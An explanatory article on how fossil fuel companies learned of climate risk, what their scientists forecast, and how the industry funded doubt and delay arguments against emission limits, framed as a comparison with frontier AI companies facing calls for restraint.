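# Fossil fuel industry doubt and delay over climate risk, and the comparison with AI companies

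## What is the dispute over climate restraint, and what do doubt and delay mean?

Fossil fuel companies and their allies have resisted limits on greenhouse gas emissions since the late 1980s, when governments began to discuss such limits seriously. Many disputed the science of global warming at first, but most later accepted it and argued instead about how fast to act, what to do and who should pay.

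Critics compare fossil fuel companies with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These AI companies face calls to accept limits because of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People disagree about whether they respond with the fuel companies' tactics, and whether it is fair to compare a danger that scientists have measured with one that is still largely a forecast.

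### Why limits cost fuel owners money

Coal, oil and natural gas hold carbon that plants and plankton took out of the air millions of years ago. Burning them puts that carbon back as carbon dioxide (CO2), a gas that lets sunlight in but keeps some of the Earth's heat from escaping to space. Much of the added CO2 stays in the air for centuries. Warming therefore depends roughly on the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, and any temperature limit implies a fixed amount that they can still emit, called a "carbon budget". The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an annual tally by a large group of research institutions, projects CO2 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. The remaining budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels is 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the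 present rate.

Companies and governments own far more fuel than that budget allows anyone to burn. Welsby, Price and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world* that nearly 60% of the world's oil and gas reserves and 90% of its coal would have to stay in the ground to meet the 1.5°C limit. Reserves are deposits that producers have already found and could extract at a profit. Oil and gas output would have to fall by an average of 3% a year until 2050, which compounds to a cut of more than half. The researchers thought these figures were probably too low, because their scenario relies on uncertain technology for removing CO2 from the air and gives only a 50% chance of meeting the limit.

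A fossil fuel reserve is an asset that its owner has spent money to find, and investors count its future sale in what they will pay for the company's shares. A law that keeps the fuel underground or eliminates demand for it destroys that value. From here on, "costly restraint" means giving up profitable activity, or accepting binding limits on it, to reduce a risk to others. An oil company that leaves a profitable field undrilled for this reason is exercising costly restraint. Mending a leaking pipe and selling the saved gas also helps the climate, but it doesn't count as costly restraint because the company gives up nothing.

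A cooler climate also benefits people all over the world, many of them not yet born, while a fairly small number of owners pay for it now. A company that holds back alone may lose the sale to a competitor. So even an executive who fully accepts the science has a reason to oppose limits, and so do governments that rely on fuel revenue. In the scenario that Welsby and colleagues modelled, Middle Eastern oil production halves in thirty years and US gas production falls by 90%. Cheaper clean energy eases the burden on everyone else but does little for the owners. The Global Carbon Budget found that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand in 2026. Fossil emissions still fell by only 0.4%, and part of that fall came from the oil shock that followed the Iran conflict.

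### Who the industry is

"The industry" here means a loose group of businesses and organisations whose income depends on fossil fuels. The best known are oil and gas producers such as ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and state-owned companies like Saudi Aramco. The group also includes coal companies such as Peabody Energy, electric utilities that burn coal and gas, and trade associations. The American Petroleum Institute represents US oil and gas companies, and the Edison Electric Institute represents investor-owned utilities. Companies and their owners also fund think tanks that publish on climate policy. Charles Koch, whose family firm refines oil, co-founded one of them, the Cato Institute in Washington.

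These groups do not always want the same thing. A gas producer can gain from a rule that closes coal plants, and a utility can build wind farms and charge its customers for them, which does not help a coal mining company. But they are all incumbents, established companies whose present business would lose from new limits.

### The decisions at stake

The industry's campaigns make most sense against the dates at which governments came close to imposing limits, or did impose them.

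- 1988: James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was warming beyond natural variation. In the same year two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments.
- 1992: Governments adopted the UN climate convention. They promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining "dangerous" and without binding cuts.
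- 1997: In the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to binding cuts averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. The United States signed and never ratified, after an industry campaign against the treaty.
- 2009–10: The US House of Representatives narrowly passed a "cap-and-trade" bill, which would have capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Senate leaders dropped the effort in 2010 without a floor vote.
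- 2015: In the Paris Agreement, nearly every country undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge.
- 2023: At COP28 in Dubai, the convention's yearly conference, governments for the first time called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems.

Three years after Dubai, governments were still fighting over that last phrase. The COP31 talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on a closing "pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text named the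 transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on climate finance. Neither account describes the failure as simply a conflict between oil interests and everyone else. Poorer countries have their own reasons to resist a text that binds them to restraint without money to pay for it.

### Denial, doubt and delay

Denial means claiming that warming isn't happening, that people aren't causing it or that it isn't harmful. A typical example is "The climate has always changed, and this time it's the sun." Such claims are at least easy to check, and the evidence against them has grown every decade.

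Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone promotes because it is useful to a sponsor, whatever the sponsor believes. An example is the claim that "scientists still disagree about the causes of warming, so it would be rash to pass laws now." The claim works if the public thinks it is too early to know, even if nobody is persuaded that warming is false. A careful scientist might have said much the same in 1980 and meant it, so the wording alone cannot show whether somebody manufactured the doubt. Much of the case against the industry therefore rests on internal memos and funding records, which can show who paid to have the claim repeated and why.

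A delay argument accepts the problem but supports postponing, weakening or shifting the duty to act, as in "Climate change is real and we take it seriously, but a carbon tax would hurt working families, and cleaner technology is only a few years off." *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) collects twelve such arguments and groups them by which of four questions they implicitly answer "no": is it our responsibility to act, are far-reaching changes necessary, is action worth its cost, and is it still possible? *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) describes the effect on a listener. The speaker never denies the problem, yet leaves the listener feeling that solving it is someone else's job, needs no great change, costs too much, or is pointless to try.

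The examples come from politicians and newspapers as well as companies. BP ran a social media campaign inviting people to work out their own carbon footprints, which shifts attention from the fuel's producer to its user. A British health secretary said that electric planes were on the horizon. The secretary general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, called his industry part of the solution. An officer of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council warned that "if fossil fuel use were to end tomorrow, the economic consequences would be catastrophic". That last claim is true, but an immediate end to fossil fuel use was not the proposal under discussion, since a managed transition takes decades.

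Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that delay arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith, and they decline to attribute motives. They suggest a working test for some arguments. The objection that a climate policy will hurt the poor is legitimate, but it becomes a delay argument when the speaker leaves out both the injustice of failing to act and the benefits a transition could bring, such as cleaner air. The test is sensible but loose, because almost any short speech leaves something out.

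The catalogue also has limits as evidence. The researchers started with their own list and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage from four countries. This method can show that the arguments exist and recur, but not how common each one is or how much the industry's money has to do with it. A trade union with no oil reserves to protect can make the same argument about jobs as an oil lobby.

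In practice, the categories overlap. Lamb and colleagues note that speakers often combine delay arguments with denial and personal attacks on scientists. A company can also fund doubt about the science in one place while promising new technology in another.

### Risk framing

Much of the argument over climate policy is framed in terms of risk. Risk framing presents a problem as probabilities and harms to be managed, rather than as a certainty or an emergency. Insurers, engineers and the IPCC all use this framing, and it is often accurate. Its political consequences are easier to see when it is compared with the alternative.

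In the 1990s a group of security scholars known as the Copenhagen School described securitisation, the process by which an issue becomes a matter of security. A speaker declares that something people value, usually a state, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that would otherwise break the normal rules of politics. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that talk of risk follows a separate logic, because a threat directly causes harm, whereas a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. Corry called turning an issue into a risk "riskification", and held that it promotes long-term, precautionary governance.

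Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013), in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, contrast describing warming as an immediate threat to the survival of an entire island, which calls for urgent counter-action, with describing it as a risk that may gradually undermine the way people live, which calls for precautions. Governments try to eliminate a threat or defend against it. They cannot eliminate a risk, so they try to become less vulnerable to it. *European Energy Union?* (Judge and Maltby, 2017) summarises Corry's argument that this usually leads to a programme of permanent changes instead of a short burst of exceptional ones.

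Von Lucke and colleagues distinguish a risk approach to climate change, which tries to prevent warming, from a security approach, which deals with the conflicts that warming might set off. They also warn that treating climate as a security matter can justify larger military budgets without addressing the root causes. Risk framing is therefore not in itself a tactic for avoiding action.

The line between the two is also less clear than Corry's terms suggest. Von Lucke and colleagues treat them as ends of a continuum. Judge and Maltby object that a sharp distinction neglects how different cultures construct risks and whether one logic can intensify into the other. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that leaders often describe climate change as an apocalypse but then adopt piecemeal, technical measures of the kind that go with risk management.

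Calling a problem a risk leaves room for delay because it does not settle the goal. Everyone wants an emergency to stop. Precautionary measures, however, aim to bring a risk to what von Lucke and colleagues call a "tolerable level", and somebody has to decide what that level is. The negotiators of 1992 left the same question open when they promised to avoid "dangerous" interference.

Economists have tried to calculate how far emissions should be cut, and their results differ widely. William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, built a model called DICE, in which economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces later economic output. Modellers use it to find the path of emission cuts that makes people best off over the whole period, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage they avoid. In Nordhaus's version, the best path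 led to 3.5°C of warming in 2100, far above the Paris limits. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) updated the model's climate science and damage estimates, drew on a range of expert views about what the present owes to future generations, and found that the UN targets could be optimal. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) also revised the model, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, and got a significantly lower optimal temperature. A digest of their paper by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, gives the new figure as 2.6°C by 2100, down from 3.6°C.

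Part of the spread comes from physics and part from ethics. The ethical part comes mainly from the choice of discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a modeller reduces the value of future harms when comparing them with present costs. Preventing a trillion dollars of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $370 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about $20 billion at 4%. Measurements of the atmosphere can't determine which rate is right, so a person who wants to do little can pick the higher one without denying anything about the climate.

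The timing is also open to dispute. If clean technology gets cheaper every year, or if research is about to narrow the uncertainty, a prudent risk manager may think it worth waiting. But CO2 accumulates in the meantime, and at the 2026 rate of emissions, each year of waiting uses up more than a quarter of the remaining 1.5°C carbon budget.

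## What did fossil fuel companies know about warming, and when?

Whether a company is being prudent when it argues for waiting depends partly on what it already knows. In 2015 reporters uncovered memos about global warming written by scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in a 1999 merger. Campaigners summed up the charge against the company with the hashtag #ExxonKnew. Saying that a company "knew" can mean that people there had received a warning, that its managers accepted the warning, or that the company knew more than the public did. The evidence that companies received warnings is very strong, but the evidence that they knew more than the public is much weaker.

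### The early warnings

The earliest known warning came out of a dispute about smog in November 1954. Oil companies were then the largest funders of the Air Pollution Foundation, a Los Angeles body that sponsored research into the city's dirty air. Samuel Epstein, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), asked the foundation to pay for a study of where the carbon in the air came from, and mentioned that rising CO2 might affect the climate and could "ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization".

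John (2024), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the climate news site DeSmog, traced the proposal through the foundation. A research committee that included the president of the Southern California Gas Company endorsed it, and a board with a member from Union Oil approved the money. The grant supported Charles David Keeling's first CO2 measurements. His later record of rising CO2 is basic evidence in climate science. In March 1955 the foundation repeated Epstein's point in a progress report sent to its contributors and made available to the public. John connects the warning to a lunch a few weeks later at which oil executives rebuked the foundation's president. But the complaints John quotes were about refinery pollution and an overly broad research programme, not CO2.

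Caltech scientists also told the American Petroleum Institute (API) in 1954 that fossil fuels were probably causing CO2 to build up, according to *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*, a chapter by Franta, a historian who studies the industry's archives. Three years later, scientists at Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, wrote a paper on how carbon from fossil fuels was diluting the natural radioactive carbon in the air and sea. The paper is the first of 101 documents in *Climate Fraud 101*, a collection by the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group, but the scientists had published it openly in a geophysics journal.

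In November 1959 the physicist Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, spoke at a symposium at Columbia University in New York marking the American oil industry's centenary. He said that burning fossil fuels could cause warming "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York", words that the researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024. Franta (2018), in *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming*, concluded that API's leaders had therefore heard of the danger before Keeling published the first part of his record in 1960. They may not have believed it. A month before the symposium a Shell scientist, M. A. Matthews, had published a paper doubting an earlier version of Teller's prediction, citing the vast scale of natural carbon cycles.

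The warnings became more official in the 1960s. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers projected that CO2 would rise by nearly 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. Frank Ikard, API's president, drew on their report in a speech to oil executives, telling them that a non-polluting way of powering cars, buses and trucks was "likely to become a national necessity", as Franta recounts. In 1968 API's own consultants at the Stanford Research Institute advised it that CO2 deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. They also thought it was time to develop technology to control CO2 emissions.

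Electric utilities heard the same message that year, when Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, warned the annual convention of the Edison Electric Institute about CO2 (Energy and Policy Institute, *Utilities knew about climate change*). By 1977 the industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, had written that if climate change proved to be a major concern, "then fossil fuel combustion will be essentially unacceptable" (quoted in Grist, *Americas electric utilities spent decades spreading climate misinformation*). *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* (Emily Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined 188 documents that utilities and affiliated groups wrote between 1968 and 2019. It found that before 1980 the utilities' messages generally matched the science, so utilities were not keeping the problem to themselves in the 1970s.

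Much less evidence has come out about coal companies. Supran and two co-authors date the coal industry's knowledge to the 1960s at the latest, based on a 2019 HuffPost article by Élan Young, *Coal Knew, Too*. In 1969 Victor Erickson of the US Commerce Department told the annual meeting of the mining engineers' professional institute that warming might require "entirely new approaches" and that it was not too early to think about the economics.

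In 1971 the French oil company Total printed a warning about climate change in its own magazine. Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta (2021), in *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, found the article in an issue on the environment with a foreword by the chief executive. Its author, François Durand-Dastès, a geographer from outside the company, predicted that CO2 would reach 400 parts per million (ppm) around 2010. It reached that level in 2015. He expected warming of 1 to 1.5°C, with possible melting at the poles and a large rise in sea level, and wrote that "the catastrophic consequences are easy to imagine". Total printed about 6,000 copies for executives, employees and business partners, and the public could read the magazine at the French National Library.

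Total did little with the warning. From 1972 to 1988, neither its magazines nor those of Elf, a French oil company it later absorbed, mentioned climate change. Like other oil companies after the 1973 oil shock, Total invested in coal, joining BP in a South African mine in 1976. Bonneuil and colleagues leave open whether its executives discussed climate change privately in those years. An article in a company magazine proves the company had the information, but is weak evidence of how many executives read it or took it seriously.

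### What managers accepted

There is more evidence from Exxon because its scientists addressed senior managers directly. In July 1977 James Black, of the company's research and engineering arm, told Exxon's Management Committee there was "general scientific agreement" that the most likely way people were influencing the climate was through CO2 from fossil fuels. He said that doubling the atmospheric CO2 concentration would warm most of the Earth by about 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two to three times as much.

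Black also showed the committee two scenarios. In one, fossil fuel production grew until about 2060 and CO2 reached about five times its pre-industrial level. In the other, production began to fall in 2025 and CO2 still doubled. Black wrote up the talk in 1978.

Two years after Black's briefing, Steve Knisely, in an Exxon planning division, worked out what it would take to limit CO2 to 440 ppm, which Knisely assumed to be fairly safe. Other energy sources would have to start replacing coal in the 1990s and supply half the world's energy by 2010. The study, which Exxon marked "proprietary", found that people could burn only about 20% of recoverable fossil fuels before CO2 doubled, an early and cruder version of the modern finding that most reserves must stay in the ground. Knisely expected CO2 to reach 400 ppm around 2010, much as Durand-Dastès had. The study also included more speculative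 ideas, such as that melting ice might set off earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

Exxon also paid for measurements and models. From 1979 it ran instruments on a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure CO2 in the air and in surface seawater, which helps show how much of the gas the oceans absorb. In 1981 its engineers considered capturing CO2 from chimneys but rejected the idea because the cost was "exorbitant". In 1982 its research arm circulated a briefing on the greenhouse effect widely among Exxon's managers. The briefing included a forecast of CO2 and temperature that company planners had made the year before. It also described a problem with waiting for proof: "once the effects are measurable, they might not be reversible".

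The managers' use of the science in business decisions is more telling than the evidence above, which doesn't show what they privately believed. In the 1970s companies discovered a gas field near the Natuna Islands in the South China Sea that was more than 70% CO2. Venting that CO2 would have made the field the world's largest single source of the gas. *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* (Franta, Patakota and Rutherford, 2026) describes a memo from about 1982–84 in which four Exxon scientists modelled pumping it into the sea instead. They calculated that this would acidify about 1,000 square kilometres of water and dissolve shells and corals, and that the gas would escape to the air within a decade anyway. In 1983 Alvin Natkin, a manager in Exxon's environmental office, advised that releasing the gases directly to the air would be the hardest option to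 "sell", partly because the greenhouse effect was becoming a global issue. He was treating the greenhouse effect as at least a reputational constraint on the project.

By the mid-1980s, warming had come to the attention of senior managers at other oil companies. Bernard Tramier, then Elf's environmental director, told Bonneuil and colleagues that Exxon staff had briefed most of the world's big oil companies at an industry meeting in Houston in 1984. That account relies on his memory 36 years later, but Elf's archive holds stronger written evidence from 1986. In an annual report to the executive committee, Tramier wrote that all models predicted warming, though its size remained undetermined, and that the build-up of greenhouse gases would "inevitably modify our environment". He added that there were already proposals to tax fossil fuels and that the industry would have to prepare to defend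 itself. The minutes show that Elf's top managers discussed the subject that March.

A Shell working group finished a confidential assessment called "The Greenhouse Effect" in 1986, and the company issued it internally in 1988. According to Franta and colleagues, the assessment listed fifteen potential effects of warming. The group also warned that seawater made more acidic by CO2 could dissolve corals and shells, kill large numbers of organisms locally, and lead to the "disappearance of complete coral islands". The Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers made the report public in 2018.

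Franta describes two scenarios that Shell's planners wrote in 1989. In "sustainable world", emissions peaked around 2000. In "global mercantilism", they kept rising, storms and droughts worsened, and refugees crossed borders in such numbers that "civilization could prove a fragile thing". Companies write contrasting scenarios to test their plans, not to forecast, but the planners evidently thought such a future plausible enough to prepare for. In the same year, a Shell executive wrote that warming could challenge "the very fabric" of the world's ecological and economic systems. That quotation comes from files that the Dutch researcher Vatan Hüzeir found and the Center for Climate Integrity summarises in *New Shell documents strengthen evidence of oil giants climate deception*. When DeSmog asked Shell about the files for *New Shell Files Could Aid Climate Cases, Attorneys Say* (2024), the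 company referred it to an earlier statement that governments must determine "the right trade-offs for society".

In 2026 the campaign site Expose Shell posted a 1966 report by the scientist James Lovelock and letters by Rothschild, presumably Victor Rothschild, who ran Shell's research at the time. The campaign claims that Shell's scientists warned the company in the 1960s and that it told them to keep quiet. If the letters support this claim, they show concern inside Shell several years before the earlier collection of its files, which covers 1970 to 1990.

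The attorney general of Massachusetts, who is suing ExxonMobil, has also disclosed more of its files. *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026) reports that they include a 1992 paper on how melting Arctic ice could affect Exxon's business, so the company presumably expected some melting. The files are not a neutral sample, because the state released them to justify demanding more evidence from ExxonMobil, as Regunberg explains in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*.

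In 1989 Duane LeVine, Exxon's manager for science and strategy, wrote a paper for the industry on how to head off limits on fossil fuels. He disagreed with those who said that science had already demonstrated climate change from an enhanced greenhouse effect. The paper seems to conflict with the other documents, but LeVine may still have accepted what Black had told the committee. Exxon scientists had made several estimates of when human-caused warming would be distinguishable from natural variation, and their middle estimate was 2000. A manager who trusted them could have expected serious warming and still said in 1989 that nobody had detected it.

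### How good Exxon's forecasts were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how precisely the company understood future warming by comparing its forecasts with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists for projections of temperature over time, and found them in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. These 12 documents gave 16 projections, because some showed high, middle and low paths for CO2. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside work.

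The researchers measured each projection from its publication date to 2019, or to its last year if that came sooner. They first compared the projected warming per decade with the average of five temperature records. But a good climate model can give the wrong temperature if its users guess future emissions wrongly. So the researchers also compared the warming per unit of "radiative forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. For CO2 they calculated it as

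forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ starting concentration).

Atmospheric CO2 rose from roughly 340 to 410 ppm between 1982 and 2019, which produced a forcing of about 1 watt per square metre. Dividing the warming by this forcing and multiplying by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of CO2, gives the warming implied by each doubling.

They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. On warming per unit of forcing, 12 passed, or 75%. If each graph or table counts once, however many CO2 paths it contains, the shares are 10 of 12 (83%) and 9 of 12 (75%), respectively. The published range of "63 to 83%" comes from these four shares. Projections with wide error bars pass this test more easily than those with none.

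The researchers also calculated a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast did than simply assuming that the temperature would not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change).

If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a model predicted 0.25°C, the model was off by 0.05°C. A forecast of no warming would have been off by 0.20°C, so the model's skill score is 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, a forecast of twice the actual warming scores zero, and any higher forecast scores below zero.

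| | Exxon and ExxonMobil | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16 (1977–2003) | 18 (1970–2007) |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score, warming per decade | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill score, warming per unit of forcing | 67% | 69% |

The 12 projections from the company's own modelling did slightly better, averaging 72% and 75%. The 1982 forecast scored 82% for warming per decade, although it narrowly failed the accuracy test. The projections that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the same measure. The projection in Black's 1977 briefing overestimated warming so badly that it scored below zero. Exxon's management heard a correct account of the direction and cause of warming that year, but with a poor estimate of its speed, and the better estimates came in the 1980s.

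Sixteen projections are a small sample, and several share a model. Two projections also appear in both sets, though Supran and colleagues found that leaving those out made almost no difference. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the industry and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in it. But their sources are public and their scoring method comes from an earlier study of academic models, so other researchers can check the result.

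### Whether the companies knew more than the public

ExxonMobil says its scientists worked in the open and learned at the same pace as everyone else. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, told Scientific American that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that its understanding had developed "along with that of the broader scientific community". He told Michigan Public (2023) that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation. TotalEnergies (2021), formerly Total, made a similar point about the 1971 article when the study of its archives appeared, saying that its knowledge was no different from what scientific journals were publishing at the time.

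The companies are largely right about the science itself. The comparison by Supran and colleagues shows that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists, but no more. Five of the twelve documents were published papers. Teller's speech appeared in a book in 1960, and Johnson told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was adding CO2 to the air. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences published an estimate of about 3°C of warming for a doubling of CO2. William Connolley, a former climate modeller, objected that "anyone who wanted to know, knew" in a comment under a blog post by Appell (2018).

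The need to move away from fossil fuels was also publicly known. In 1979 the engineer John Laurmann argued in *Science* that replacing one energy source with another takes decades, so work had to start at once. Franta lists Knisely's internal study alongside six published studies from 1977 to 1983, including one by William Nordhaus, that estimated how low CO2 could be kept. Most put the lowest achievable peak between 400 and 420 ppm, which was more optimistic than Knisely's 440 ppm.

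Franta and colleagues make the best case that companies were sometimes ahead of public science. They used a language-model search tool on more than 1,100 industry documents, checked the results against the originals, and found five relevant to coral reefs. Shell's working group had described the danger to corals by 1986, whereas the IPCC played down the threat from ocean heatwaves in its 1990 report and did not fully acknowledge the reefs' vulnerability until 1996. But the IPCC is a slow and cautious body to compare the companies with. One of the five documents records a question that the US Department of Energy wanted researchers to answer. Another is the proceedings of a 1988 conference, partly funded by API and Texaco, at which government scientists discussed coral bleaching. The companies were ahead of the official consensus, but they got much of their information from public science.

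ExxonMobil is only partly right to cite shared uncertainty about warming. Its scientists did report about as much uncertainty as outside researchers (±21% around their average projection, compared with ±16%), but their range excluded zero. According to Supran and colleagues, the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen, so critics now focus on the contrast with what the company said in public.

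Laurmann's article was public in the sense that a specialist could find it, but few voters or shareholders read *Science*. The public also had no access to the companies' own conclusions about what the science meant for their business. In 1979 an investor could have worked out that CO2 limits threatened the value of oil and coal reserves, but had no way to know that an Exxon planner had calculated that most of the fuel would have to stay in the ground.

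## How was doubt about climate science organised and paid for?

Exxon's scientists understood warming about as well as academics did, and they published much of their work. From the late 1980s, however, oil companies and their allies paid to tell a far larger audience that the science was too unsettled to act on. They used a method that cigarette makers had worked out decades earlier:

1. Choose a real gap in knowledge. In 1990 scientists could not say how much of the recent warming was natural, or how clouds would respond to more CO2. Campaigners can dwell on gaps like these without saying anything false.
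2. Find critics with credentials. A handful is enough, and they may be perfectly sincere.
3. Pay an organisation that looks independent to publish and promote them. Readers discount what an oil company says about oil, but they may trust a think tank. A "front group" is an organisation that speaks for a sponsor's interest while appearing independent of it.
4. Ask the press for equal time. A reporter who wants to be fair quotes one critic and one mainstream scientist, and the audience concludes that experts are evenly split.
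5. Cite the resulting controversy as a reason to wait.

Mobil made that final argument in 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol. In an advertorial, a paid advertisement that looks like a newspaper opinion article, it urged "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto" because "the science is not conclusive". Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined this advertorial and dozens of others in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

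None of these steps is improper on its own. Scientists disagree, companies may support think tanks, and newspapers should print minority views. A sponsor manufactures doubt when it arranges the whole sequence because it needs the controversy. The method works best when the audience doesn't know who paid for it.

### What the cigarette makers worked out

Solid evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Research money would let them amplify sceptics and keep a dispute going among scientists.

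In 1969 marketing staff at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson proposed putting arguments about smoking and health into its advertisements. "Doubt is our product," they wrote. They thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and "the means of establishing a controversy". The company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand on focus groups, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

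That famous memo came from one company's marketing department. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, is better evidence of a common strategy. Panzer told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (SourceWatch also reproduces the passage). He called this a "holding strategy". It was meant to gain time, which the industry could do without winning the scientific argument.

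When smokers sued, tobacco companies changed their story. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor complained that the companies were now telling courts that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so smokers had only themselves to blame. ExxonMobil's claim that it learned about warming at the same pace as everyone else resembles this defence, although it is largely true of the science.

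The campaigns over tobacco and climate shared people as well as methods. In their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a small group of American physicists from one dispute to the next. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In 1984 he helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank that first defended President Reagan's missile shield and later disputed climate science. Fred Singer, another of the physicists, challenged the evidence on ozone depletion before turning to warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these scientists acted less for money than from a Cold War conviction that environmental regulation led towards socialism. If so, the industry only had to promote views they already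 held. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a review of research on the subject, credits the book with the idea that other interests later took up tobacco's "playbook".

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the Marshall Institute and its associates with the tobacco, coal and sugar industries and the pesticide maker Syngenta. They counted 28 tactics, five of which every group had used: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government. Three of the groups had appealed to journalists' sense of balance or courted the press in similar ways.

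Goldberg and Vandenberg conclude that the shared tactics are the most effective, but their evidence can't show that because they chose well-known cases of manufactured doubt and did not compare them with failed campaigns or honest scientific disputes. Environmental groups also recruit eminent scientists and criticise weak studies. The list of tactics is useful for describing a campaign once other evidence has shown that somebody organised one.

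### The industry's plans, 1988 to 1998

For climate change, much of that evidence comes from the industry's own planning documents. In 1980, with advice from outside public relations consultants, Exxon drew up a communications plan on the greenhouse effect to reach "opinion leaders who are not scientists". In a 1988 memo, it set out to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about an enhanced greenhouse effect, as Supran and Oreskes recount.

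That uncertainty was real in 1988, and Exxon's own scientists did not expect to detect human-caused warming until about 2000. The memo is therefore evidence that Exxon chose to stress the uncertainty, not that it planned to lie. That choice became harder to defend after the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, because Exxon's public message stayed much the same.

In 1991, coal and electricity companies tested a blunter message through a new body, the Information Council on the Environment, which ran newspaper and radio advertisements in a few small American cities. Their goal, according to their planning papers, was "repositioning" global warming as a theory instead of a fact. The council's scientific advisers included Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia and the climatologist Robert Balling, both of whom appeared again in later campaigns. The effort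 collapsed within months, after the planning papers leaked to the press.

The Global Climate Coalition was larger and lasted longer, from 1989 to 2002. It lobbied and ran publicity for fossil fuel producers, car makers and other heavy industry. *'A Pretty Ugly History'* (Dembicki, 2025), a DeSmog investigation, describes its 1990s media campaigns as attempts to persuade the public that human-caused climate change wasn't real. The coalition also sponsored much of the advertising against the Kyoto treaty. Exxon was a founding member. BP and Shell were also members, but both left in the late 1990s.

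In 1995 the coalition's technical advisers, including Mobil staff, drafted an internal primer on climate science. They found that the theories of the "contrarians", the scientists who rejected the mainstream view, offered no convincing arguments against the conventional model of warming from greenhouse gases. This is stronger evidence than Exxon's 1988 memo, because the coalition's own experts had rejected the contrarians' arguments. A member could still have honestly believed that nobody knew how large the warming would be, but it could no longer cite the contrarians in good faith as evidence that the basic science was in dispute.

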